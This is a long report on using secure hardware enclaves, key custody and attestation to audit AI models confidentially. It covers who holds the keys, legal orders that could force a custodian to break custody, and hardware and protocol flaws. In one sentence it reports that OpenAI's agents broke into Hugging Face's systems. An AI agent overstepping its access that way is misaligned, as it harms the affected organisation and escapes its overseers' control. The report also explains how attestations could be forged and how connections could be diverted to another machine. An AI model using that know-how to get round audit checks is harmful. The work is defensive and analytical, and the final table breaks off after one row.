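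The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as ordinary software, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on a chip. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. All 91 cases in the accompanying test suite passed, but the suite uses made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU.

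OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Pogorelec points out that a broker cannot tell a signature made by a genuine chip from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the chip.

OPAQUE designed the manifest for companies that send models to customers, and the auditor signs it only if it is also the custodian. The format could record what a developer and a custodian had agreed for an audit, but it doesn't determine who the custodian should be.

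### Candidates for the weights key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic favour the developer. They argue that if anyone else hosts the KMS and only software policies restrain the host, the host could decrypt the weights as soon as it obtained the encrypted copy. The developer already has the weights, so holding the key gives it no new power over them. (Anthropic is itself a developer, which doesn't make the argument wrong.)

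A developer that holds the weights key can refuse to start an audit or to let it continue, and an auditor may object to this arrangement. However, the weights key does not decrypt the auditor's questions, and the auditor can make a refusal public, as Transluce plans to do at OpenAI. Moving the key elsewhere would help only after the developer had supplied an encrypted model, and the developer would still choose which model to encrypt.

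If the developer keeps its KMS on its own machine, an intruder cannot edit the policy through a cloud account. But the developer then has to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and check attestations correctly, all of which are hard to engineer. A cloud provider's KMS is more convenient and may already support checks on enclaves, but the provider then stores the encrypted weights and the policy, so it has both $C$ and $E$.

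Cloud providers say they restrict their own staff's access. Amazon promises no operator access in the terms for its Nitro system, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's security claims in 2023. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite both but note that such controls are difficult for outsiders to verify. A review of staff access also does not cover break-ins through a stolen customer account.

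It makes sense for auditors to hold the keys to their own questions. But the developer then cannot inspect the encrypted output, as in AVERI's evaluation of Gemini, so it depends on the approved code to release only answers.

Giving the auditor the key to the weights too would let it repeat a test without asking permission. It would also make the auditor a target for theft, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that attackers already try to steal from auditors. The closest published design to this arrangement is NVIDIA's, if the auditor takes the customer's role, because the on-premises KMS may then be in the same building as the encrypted weights. NVIDIA maintains that the model provider controls the keys. The provider does write the policy, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about placing the KMS so close to the weights.

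NVIDIA addresses this by separating the roles. The customer may not have the model keys, and the key-release authority does not administer the machines by default. That should stop an ordinary administrator at the site from getting the weights. But NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, so the disagreement is about whether separating duties is strong enough protection for weights this valuable.

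A government body has no competing product and may already handle classified test material. But a developer might well see a foreign government as a potential thief. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, following a RAND report on securing weights, count the most capable states among the thieves that the highest security levels must withstand. NVIDIA's list of parties includes no government body, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't propose one as custodian either. In the Cambridge design, a regulator oversees the audit by approving the test program and questions, but it holds no weights key and never handles the model.

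Neutral trustees already exist as commercial services. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a trustee built on two products from the security company Fortanix. One product checks attestations against policy, and the other stores and releases keys. Other suppliers could do the same job. A neutral trustee has no stake in the score, and neither side could quietly change its rules. But someone still has to watch the trustee, and a trustee paid by the developer would have a reason to please the developer.

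Confidential AI partly addresses this problem by running the key broker inside an enclave. The customer stores the encrypted weights, the model provider controls the policy, and the key and the weights come together only inside a second enclave. If the broker works as intended, its operators cannot read the key. Whoever writes the policy can still send the key elsewhere. If both enclaves use the same maker's chips, a single hardware flaw could affect both.

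In one of their options, Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further and put the KMS in the same enclave as the model. The enclave generates the key and never releases it, so no company is the custodian in the usual sense. They read the RAND report's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this. The practical difficulty is that some enclaves have no lasting private storage, so the KMS has to stay switched on and keep the key in encrypted memory. The design also protects only that copy of the model, so a backup or an unencrypted original elsewhere would defeat it. The strictest version would prevent even the developer from accessing its own weights.

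### Requiring several parties to agree

Shared approval means that no party can act alone. In PySyft, the developer and the auditor must both approve the code before it runs, which controls what happens to the weights and questions once they are in the enclave. In OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the builder and the custodian must both sign the policy that determines which software can get the key.

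In both rules, as described, software enforces the requirement to agree, and neither rule gives each party half of a key. If the custodian runs OPAQUE's broker on a machine it fully controls, it needs the builder's signature only as long as nobody tampers with the broker. PySyft runs inside the enclave, where both parties can check its hash, so its rule is harder for one of them to get around.

The usual objection to shared approval is deadlock. In an audit with two parties this costs little, because either could already stop the audit by withholding its weights or questions. Each further party adds a real veto. Suppose $n$ custodians must all agree, each has a probability $p$ of wrongly approving a release, and each has a probability $q$ of failing to approve a proper one. If they act independently, the chances of a wrongful release and of a blocked audit are

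$$p^n \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With three custodians and $p = q = 0.05$ (invented figures), the chance of a wrongful release is about 1 in 8,000, and a proper audit stalls about one time in seven. Wrongful release is more likely than this if the custodians all rely on the same verifier, because one false verdict could mislead all three.

### When one company fills every role

The developer gains some security from running its own cloud and verifier, because no outside company stores its encrypted weights or controls a policy that could release them. Almost all of the disadvantages fall on the auditor.

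A cloud provider must collude with the chip maker to fake an enclave only if the auditor checks the chip maker's signature itself. If the auditor instead relies on a verdict signed by the provider, as AVERI did with Google's, the provider could in principle approve a machine that was not an enclave on its own authority. A provider that is also the developer has a motive that an ordinary cloud company lacks, because it would benefit from seeing the questions. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but AVERI's protection against it came from Google's honesty and reputation, which the hardware was supposed to make less important.

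A large cloud company has a lot to lose from issuing a false verdict. Amazon, which vouched for its own machines in the Cambridge prototype, also had less to gain from one because it did not own the model being tested.

A separate verifier would solve part of the problem. The model company Cohere uses one in a commercial service, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel's service as the verifier. On a machine with an Intel processor, the verdict then comes from a company the customer had to trust anyway. The auditor could also verify the report directly, as the design behind Google's pilot allows. Neither change would reveal what the developer's unread code does with the questions after the enclave decrypts them.

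### Arrangements that audits have used

Published audits in enclaves have used only a few of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Each owner sends its own asset to the enclave, and both approve the code | the 2024 trial with public assets; Google's 2026 pilots with secret ones |
| The auditor encrypts the questions and decrypts the answers | AVERI's evaluation of Gemini |
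| The developer's own company verifies the attestation | Google's 2026 pilots |
| Companies other than the developer verify it | the 2024 trial; Cohere's commercial service, which is not an audit |
| A KMS or trustee releases a stored weights key after attestation | commercial products and reference designs, but no published audit |
| The Weight Custody Manifest | a software demonstration and OPAQUE's own hardware runs |
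| An auditor or a government body holds the weights key | no published audit |

No published audit has yet combined a proprietary model with a verifier independent of its developer.

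## Who could be legally compelled to break custody

A custodian that protects a key from theft may still have to obey an order from a court or a government minister. How much the order could achieve depends on what the custodian can technically do and which countries have jurisdiction over it.

Custody of the weights gives a developer little protection from its own government, which could simply order the developer to hand over its unencrypted copy. Custody matters more when a foreign government wants the weights, or when any government wants the auditor's test questions. An intelligence agency might well want unpublished questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons.

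### Four kinds of order

| Order | What it would give the government | Does "we hold no key" answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a stored key | the means to decrypt a file it has already obtained | yes, if it is true |
| Release a key to unapproved software | the key, sent to software of the government's choice | no, because the custodian only has to change the release policy |
| Sign software or a certificate | an altered program or a fake chip that looks genuine | no, because the signer uses a different key and never hands it over |
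| Keep silent | time, since the other parties do not know what has happened | no |

Even if a custodian holds no key, somebody could still read the stored weights by editing the key release policy or by producing false evidence that the key store accepts.

Suppose a key store runs inside an enclave and releases its key only to software whose hash is on an approved list, which contains one hash, 58d0 (the hashes here are invented). An order to hand over the key would fail because nobody can extract it. But the government could order the administrator to add c7e3, the hash of software the government wrote, and the key store would then release the key to that software. If nobody can edit the list, the government could order the chip maker to certify a fake chip that reports 58d0 whatever software it is running. If the policy instead accepts any software signed by a particular company, the government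 could get the key by ordering that company to sign an altered version.

A transparency log makes an order to alter the software hard to keep secret, because the company has to publish the altered software's hash. But a fake chip that reports an approved hash would leave no new entry in the log.

The effect of a legal order also depends on its timing. AVERI's prompts were readable inside Google's enclave only while it was running, so a later order to Google could not have recovered them from there. AVERI had its own copy, so an order to AVERI could have recovered them. Stored weights stay exposed to an order for as long as the encrypted file and a way to get the key both exist.

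### American orders for stored data and keys

The main provision of the CLOUD Act of 2018, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires a service provider to disclose communications and customer records in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores them abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) quotes the legal definition of a remote computing service, which covers anyone offering computer storage or processing to the public. Commercial cloud providers fit this definition well, so the Act probably covers encrypted weights that a developer stores with them.

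Developers and auditors that only store their own files do not provide this kind of service, but investigators can still use ordinary warrants and subpoenas against them.

The U.S. Department of Justice says the Act gave investigators no new authority. To get the contents of an account, they need a judge to find probable cause that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. A government that simply wanted a powerful model could not meet this test, because it would have to show that the weights were evidence of a crime.

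Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control," as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out, so it is arguable whether the phrase covers a key in a cloud provider's key management system. If the provider can edit the key's release policy, a court might decide that it controls the key. The provider has a better case that it does not control the key if only the customer can edit the policy.

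The CLOUD Act also lets the US make agreements that allow a foreign government to send orders directly to American providers. These orders may not target US persons, which include companies incorporated in the US, so a foreign government could not use them to seek an American developer's weights. The agreements are "encryption neutral", meaning they neither require providers to decrypt data nor prevent a government from ordering decryption under its own law.

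The best-known American case about handing over a key involved Lavabit, a small email company. In 2013 a federal court ordered it to surrender the private key that protected all its customers' connections, although investigators were interested in only one customer. The owner eventually complied and shut the service down. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty for contempt, but only because Lavabit had failed to raise its main objections in the lower court, and it did not decide whether the government was entitled to the key. Custodians should use a separate key for each audit, because an order about one model could otherwise expose the others.

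### Compelled signing and the 2016 Apple case

The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to uphold an order requiring a phone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it, and whether investigators could manage without its help.

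In February 2016 a judge in California used the same Act to order Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple did not have the passcode, so the FBI wanted it to write and sign a version of the phone's software without the limits on guessing passcodes. Apple's signature was necessary because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. Apple objected that the order went beyond what the Act allowed, would put other customers at risk, and would violate its freedom of speech by forcing it to write and sign code. In March the government got into the phone another way and withdrew its request, so no higher court ruled on these objections. A judge in New York had refused a similar request in a drugs case a few weeks earlier.

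The Apple dispute is the closest American precedent for an order to sign something that would defeat an enclave, but it leaves the law unsettled. Under the 1977 test, a chip maker could argue that it is much further removed from an audit than Apple was from a phone running Apple's software. The government could reply that signing one certificate is far less work than rewriting an operating system. The chip maker might have a stronger free-speech argument than Apple did, because a certificate for a fake chip is a false statement as well as a piece of data. But the 1977 case shows that a company can receive such an order without being suspected of anything.

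### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. They could direct American communication providers to help and keep the collection secret. JURIST's *Controversy and Change* (2024) explains that a 2024 law widened the definition of a provider. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of US companies and organisations.

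Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but this did not end collection under it. Existing directives remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). A special court can still order providers to obey them and hold providers in contempt if they refuse. The same court ruled in 2008 that directives issued under an earlier expired law remained enforceable.

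In March, the court reportedly approved the current programme for a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not renewed the law by then, agencies will generally need a court order for each target. In November, supporters were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names two senior Democrats among them.

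Section 702 does not allow agencies to target an American developer, but it does allow them to target foreign auditors outside the US if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence. That includes the staff of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which sent private prompts to an enclave in Google's cloud. Nothing suggests that any agency targeted them. If the enclave worked as intended, Google could have supplied only encrypted traffic and records of who connected and when.

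It is less clear whether a directive could make a provider change its software so that the provider could read the traffic. The law required providers to give the government the "assistance" it needed for the collection, a broad term. The court's orders are classified when issued, so outsiders may not know whether the government has asked for such a change.

### Key disclosure and capability notices in the UK

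British law has separate powers for obtaining a key and for making a company keep the ability to decrypt.

Sections 49 to 51 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allow the authorities to demand a key. The power applies to anyone who has a key to information that the authorities have lawfully obtained or are likely to obtain, so it could cover an auditor or a trustee as well as a cloud provider. The demand must be proportionate, and the authorities must have no other reasonable way to make the information readable. Someone who has both the key and the encrypted information can normally supply the decrypted information and keep the key. In special circumstances the authorities can insist on the key, but they must first consider what else it unlocks. A person who no longer has a key may have to hand over any information that would help to find it, so deleting a key just before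 an order arrives may not free them from the order.

The Act exempts keys intended only for electronic signatures, provided that nobody has used them for anything else. A chip maker's certification key and a verifier's signing key should both qualify. The exemption only prevents orders under this Act to disclose the key, and does not address orders to sign something with it.

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice first. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of that operator", and the government can send it to companies abroad.

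If the developer encrypts its weights before uploading them, the cloud provider did not apply that protection, so an order to remove it would be hard to justify under this clause. It is less clear whether the clause covers the encryption of enclave memory, because that happens inside the provider's own machine and the government could argue that the chip applies it on the provider's behalf. The clause is also only one item on an open-ended list of possible obligations.

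A cloud provider probably counts as a telecommunications operator under the Act, which defines the term broadly. An AI developer that offers a chatbot might too. A company that only sells chips seems unlikely to count, but a chip maker that also runs an online verification service is harder to classify.

Under section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary must consult the company before giving a notice, and must consider the cost and whether compliance is technically feasible. A company that receives a notice must comply, and neither it nor its staff may reveal that the notice exists without permission. The notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds to it. British courts can enforce notices against companies abroad only if they relate to interception or communications data. This excludes equipment interference, the legal term for government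 hacking, which seems the most natural way to obtain a file of weights.

### What Apple's dispute shows about holding no key

Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature stores encryption keys on customers' own devices, so Apple cannot read the iCloud files the feature protects. The British government responded with a technical capability notice, and Apple withdrew the feature in the UK in February 2025. The notice's terms are still secret, but Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the feature. Without the keys, Apple could not decrypt a customer's protected files on demand, but this did not protect it from an order about how it designed its service.

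The dispute also shows how long a government can keep such an order secret. Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in early 2025. The government asked to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April. In August the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, a page by Privacy International, one of the groups bringing a parallel case, cites press reports from October of a second notice aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

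Throughout this time, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, upheld that position against a freedom-of-information request (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The tribunal rejected the government's position on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that the notice existed. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress, who said that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss details with Congress.

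The tribunal has not decided whether the notice was lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. According to Martin, the government maintains that the notice only requires Apple to keep an ability it already had.

A custodian in Apple's position could likewise stop offering its service, which would protect the weights and questions but also stop the audit. The custodian could not tell the auditor why it had stopped. An auditor could ask for a contract that requires the custodian to report any government demand, but the contract cannot override a legal duty of silence.

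### China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. The counter-terrorism law requires telecommunications and internet companies to provide technical support, including decryption. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations.

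The intelligence law does not list particular kinds of help, so its wording could cover any of the four orders. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends in practice, particularly to a Chinese company's business abroad. A foreign auditor considering a Chinese custodian would struggle to identify an order the custodian could confidently refuse.

The Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. A Chinese cloud provider with American customers could therefore receive a US order that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

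### The European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a court or prosecutor in one member state order a service provider to produce electronic evidence in a criminal case. Like the CLOUD Act, it applies wherever the provider stores the data. A provider that holds the data in encrypted form must hand it over, but the regulation does not require the provider to decrypt it.

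National laws can go further, and intelligence work remains largely a national matter. France requires companies that supply encryption services to give authorised officials the means to decrypt, unless the companies can show that they are unable to do so. A company that holds no key could use this defence, but the law leaves open whether a company that can edit a release policy is "unable" to decrypt.

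The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with European law. Weights would usually count as non-personal data. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Frankfurt could therefore receive a US warrant that conflicts with this rule. The U.S. Department of Justice expects American courts to weigh both countries' interests in such conflicts, so a European prohibition would help the provider's case but wouldn't guarantee that it won.

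The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves alone don't meet the requirements for protection from non-European law in France's cloud certification scheme. The usual threat model for enclaves excludes attacks by chip makers and by anyone powerful enough to coerce them. ANSSI also warns that customers who use the cloud provider's own key service still have to trust the provider, so it recommends a separate key provider or a key service that customers run themselves.

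### Spreading custody across countries

Shared approval gives less protection than it seems to if one government can give orders to all the custodians. Let $J_i$ be the set of countries whose orders custodian $i$ would have to obey. If $n$ custodians must all approve the release of a key, a single country can force it only if that country is in every set:

$$J_1 \cap J_2 \cap \dots \cap J_n \neq \emptyset$$

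An American developer, a British auditor and a German trustee may all be subject to legal orders from the same country. US courts can claim power over a foreign company that does enough business in America, and British notices can be sent abroad. If the trustee has many American customers and the auditor has an office in San Francisco, the US may have power over all three.

The calculation also covers only the custodians. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and a government that could make them certify a fake chip would not need the custodians' approval. It would still need the encrypted weights, which the cloud provider could supply.

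The next table shows how settled the law is for each custodian in each jurisdiction. The entries apply only if the country has legal power over the custodian and the conditions for the order are met. "Settled" means the law clearly covers the demand, "argued" means there are serious arguments on both sides, and "untested" means the question is open and none of the cases above comes close to resolving it.

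| Custodian | United States | United Kingdom | China | European Union | Could it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | its files (settled); signing altered software (argued) | a key it holds (settled); a capability notice (untested for AI developers) | help with intelligence work (settled duty, argued limits) | a key it holds, depending on national law | yes for the weights; for the questions, only by altering code that handles them |
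| Cloud provider | customers' files (settled); keys in its own key store (argued) | a key it holds (settled); a capability notice (limits now before the tribunal) | decryption support (settled) | customers' files (settled); decryption only under national law | yes for encrypted files; readable ones only if it can get the key or alter trusted software |
| Chip maker | a false certificate (untested) | disclosure of a signing key excluded under the 2000 Act (settled); a false certificate (untested) | help with intelligence work (argued limits) | a false certificate (untested) | yes, but it would also need someone to send data to the fake chip |
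| Auditor | its questions (settled) | its questions or their key (settled) | help with intelligence work (argued limits) | its questions, under national law | yes for the questions; no for the weights unless it holds their key |
| Trustee | a stored key (argued); a policy change (untested) | a stored key (settled); a policy change (untested) | help with intelligence work (argued limits) | a stored key, depending on national law | yes, if it can read the key or edit the policy |

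The court cases behind these entries involved telephone records, an email service, a locked phone and customers' cloud files, but none involved a model's weights. A judge deciding the first case about weights would have to reason by analogy. Weights differ from a customer's messages in an important way, because a government that obtained the weights could use the model as well as read evidence from it.

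### Laws that give auditors and regulators access

Legal compulsion can also help an audit. The strongest power belongs to the European Commission, which can evaluate a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act if the developer's documents don't establish compliance or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

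The Commission may ask for access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, secure hardware or key custody. A developer could argue that an enclave is an appropriate technical means because it allows deep testing without a copy of the weights. The Commission could argue that some investigations require more access than that. The article also allows the Commission to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, which would be an obvious place to address enclaves.

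The Act's confidentiality rules mainly protect companies' trade secrets and source code from disclosure by officials and experts. Article 92 does not give the experts a right to keep their questions from the developer.

American law gives auditors less. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California's SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report the incident, according to Goyal and colleagues. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The outside investigators therefore worked on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

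From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to get independent audits. This should strengthen auditors' bargaining position, because a developer that refuses all reasonable access will have trouble getting the audit it needs. But auditors may still not get deep access or be able to hide their questions from the developer.

Goyal and colleagues note that federal bills have also proposed audit requirements. One bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), dates from July 2026. It gives auditors no rights unless Congress passes it, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

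## How far the hardware can be trusted

A government may be able to order a company to defeat an enclave, and an attacker who finds a flaw in the hardware can do so without the company's help. In October 2025, ANSSI concluded that enclaves add a significant layer of defence but are not secure enough to protect data from a hostile administrator who carries out a targeted attack.

### Which attackers an enclave can resist

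ANSSI divides attackers into four groups. The last column of this table applies them to an audit.

| Attacker | ANSSI's assessment | In an audit, this could be |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | ordinary isolation should be adequate, and an enclave adds to it | an unrelated company in the same cloud |
| An administrator of the machine | enclaves exist to stop this attacker, but only make the attack harder | staff of the developer or cloud provider |
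| Someone with physical access | the makers promise no protection | whoever owns the building |
| The chip maker, a supplier, or someone able to coerce them | the makers promise no protection | a government |

An enclave protects its user from an administrator only if the user checks every piece of software in it and hardens that software against the host machine. ANSSI considers both difficult. An ordinary operating system trusts the hardware it runs on, but inside an enclave it has to treat anything the host sends as a possible attack. The cloud provider also often supplies the first code that runs in the enclave. ANSSI found that no cloud service for confidential virtual machines (enclaves that hold a whole operating system) let customers audit the full chain of software. In Google's pilot, AVERI similarly could not rebuild the operating system to check its hash.

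Certification doesn't fill this gap. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, laboratories test products against published security requirements. ANSSI has certified several enclaves under it, but none that lets a remote user verify what is running. In October 2025 the scheme had no set of requirements for such remote verification. Buyers had to rely on the makers' documentation and on outside researchers looking for flaws.

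ANSSI advises anyone who distrusts a cloud provider to choose another one, or to use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access. This works for an organisation protecting its own data. But in an audit, two organisations have secrets to protect, and putting the machine in either one's building leaves the other's secrets exposed.

### What the chip makers exclude

Physical attacks are explicitly outside the security targets that hardware makers set themselves, according to ANSSI. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists further exclusions:

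- side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing
- a malicious software image supplied by the model provider
- vulnerable code for running the model, or an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- an operator who switches the machine off or refuses to start it

An auditor would fear that a dishonest developer, as the model provider, might supply a malicious software image. To address this risk, NVIDIA says the parties should agree beforehand on the software, its network connections and what it may log. It adds that uses needing high assurance may still require source-code review or reproducible builds.

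The exclusion of physical attacks matters most if the developer owns the building that houses the hardware. This does not further expose the weights, which the developer already has. But it puts the auditor's questions at risk, and a developer that could forge an attestation could also make up the score. Google owned the machines in its pilots, so AVERI's protection depended partly on Google not attacking its own hardware.

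If the auditor owned the building, the developer would face the same problem with its weights. A commercial cloud keeps both parties away from the machine, but they then have to trust the cloud provider.

### Failures reported in September 2026

*Mior* (September 2026) reports that a malicious host, using only software, could read and change the memory of enclaves based on AMD's SEV-SNP technology, or forge their attestations. This is more serious for AMD's guarantees than a physical attack, because the main purpose of such an enclave is to keep out a malicious host.

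*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker with physical access can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and can forge attestations on Intel's TDX. The researchers coordinated the disclosure with both companies.

A forged attestation would undermine the audit's result as well as its privacy, because an operator could claim that the approved test had produced any score it liked. ANSSI advises users to install fixes promptly and to check the version number in each attestation to reject machines with known flaws. Older audits are harder to judge. If researchers find a flaw in 2026, an attestation from 2025 still has a valid signature, but a reader can no longer be sure that nobody exploited the flaw before they found it.

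A genuine attestation can also cover a weak key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) write in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that some AMD Zen 5 processors could supply numbers that were not random enough while reporting success. If software in an enclave used such numbers to create its keys, the chip would sign the public key without checking whether an outsider could guess the private one. Sardar and colleagues do not say that this has compromised any particular service.

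Finally, attestation depends on sound cryptographic algorithms. ANSSI notes that weak cryptography has already caused failures, citing a flaw in how AMD processors verified the signatures on their microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. Google's security team reported the flaw in 2024.

### Connections that reach the wrong machine

When a browser connects to a bank, the TLS protocol uses a certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. Some enclave services use a variant, attested TLS, in which the server sends an attestation in place of the certificate. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) formally analysed attested TLS protocols in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* and found that the protocols confirm what software the server is running but not whose server it is.

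Suppose a client expects to connect to a company's enclave in Paris. An attacker could divert the connection to an enclave in another country that runs the same software, and the client would accept it. If the attacker has broken that machine's protection, the client's data is exposed. A single compromised enclave anywhere could endanger every connection that relies on these protocols.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which the client accepts evidence from a genuine enclave while connected to an attacker's machine. They call this a relay attack, and their September draft follows the response of several suppliers:

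| Affected software | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI | published a warning in March 2026 and two more in August |
| A project adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | archived in July |
| Privasys | acknowledged the flaw in July and changed its method in September |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | published warnings in July and August; still vulnerable, according to the draft |
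| Meta's AI | still vulnerable, according to the draft |

The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, covers only Cocos AI, which had no patch when the record appeared in March. According to the record, an attacker must first extract a temporary private key, so the relay attack works only if some other protection has already failed.

Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They compare its severity score of 7.5 out of 10 with scores between 2.5 and 5.9 for several hardware flaws. The comparison omits two serious hardware failures on their list, WireTap and TEE.fail, because they have no score. Both require physical access, which the hardware makers exclude from their threat models.

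Under the assumptions in *TEE Anchor* (2026), diversion is a threat only if the connection ends at a machine that someone can physically attack. The paper proposes that clients also check that the machine belongs to an organisation they trust to guard it. But the AMD failure can be exploited with software alone, so physical security would not be enough unless clients also rejected the affected machines.

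The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the problem. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that ties the attestation to the connection and keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity. It also calls for the group to involve researchers in formal analysis while it writes the standard, which could catch such flaws before companies build products on it.

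Progress has been slow. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. By September the group had adopted a document on use cases but none of the rival protocol drafts. The IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* records part of the disagreement in March, when Yaron Sheffer asked the group to adopt a draft protocol that puts attestation during connection set-up, and Sardar objected that it fell outside the group's charter. Sardar and colleagues want suppliers to attest after set-up. Their paper presents one side of this dispute, not the IETF's position.

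### The case for using enclaves anyway

Some people accept that enclaves have serious flaws but still want to use them to oversee AI. Gloria Z (2026) argues for this in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a review written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The review mainly considers how rival countries could verify an agreement to restrict AI.

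Companies such as Apple and Google already have a commercial reason to use secure enclaves, because they sell or plan AI services in which the operator cannot read users' data. A user's software has to check the enclave's attestation before it sends anything, and an auditor would do much the same. Governments would then add requirements to a system that companies had already paid for, which should be easier than persuading them to build one.

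The other argument is that, with an enclave, monitoring AI for misuse would not require mass surveillance. The enclave could run only software that filters dangerous requests and logs how the model is used, and an auditor could check that software without reading anyone's conversations.

Gloria Z groups the remaining problems by how hard they are to solve. Software bugs, outdated versions and even many hardware flaws have known fixes, and years of testing could make enclaves more reliable. Reproducible builds and open chip designs need money and cooperation. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have begun publishing chip designs, but outsiders still can't see much of how factories make the chips.

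For two problems there is no settled solution. One is accounting for all of a company's computing. A machine can run an approved enclave alongside an unapproved one, and neither can see the other. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, that hides 1 per cent of its work. It would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI, after

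$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}\times 0.01} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or a little under four months. An audit of one named model does not need such complete accounting, but an audit of everything a company runs would.

The other problem is having to trust the chip makers with the keys behind every attestation. Gloria Z considers this the hardest thing to accept about the hardware, especially if all the makers are in one country.

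The review and ANSSI agree more than their tones suggest. Gloria Z finds current enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for a treaty between countries, but expects most of the flaws to be fixable. ANSSI notes that attackers have regularly got around enclaves' protections in the ten years since they appeared. Commercial demand is also a weaker reason to expect fixes when the audited developer is dishonest. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little from protecting their services against extreme adversaries, and ordinary customers may never pay for protection against the owner of the building where the hardware sits.

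### One audit on several makers' chips

Schnabl and colleagues suggested repeating an audit on different makers' hardware so that no single maker could fake the result. The drawback is that every machine needs the full weights and questions.

Let $b$ be the chance that an attacker can break any one maker's enclave, and suppose the failures are independent. If $n$ makers' enclaves must all report the same score, the chances of a faked result and of a leak are

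$$b^n \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-b)^n.$$

With an invented $b$ of 10 per cent, the figures are:

| Rule | Chance of a faked result | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Use one maker | 10% | 10% |
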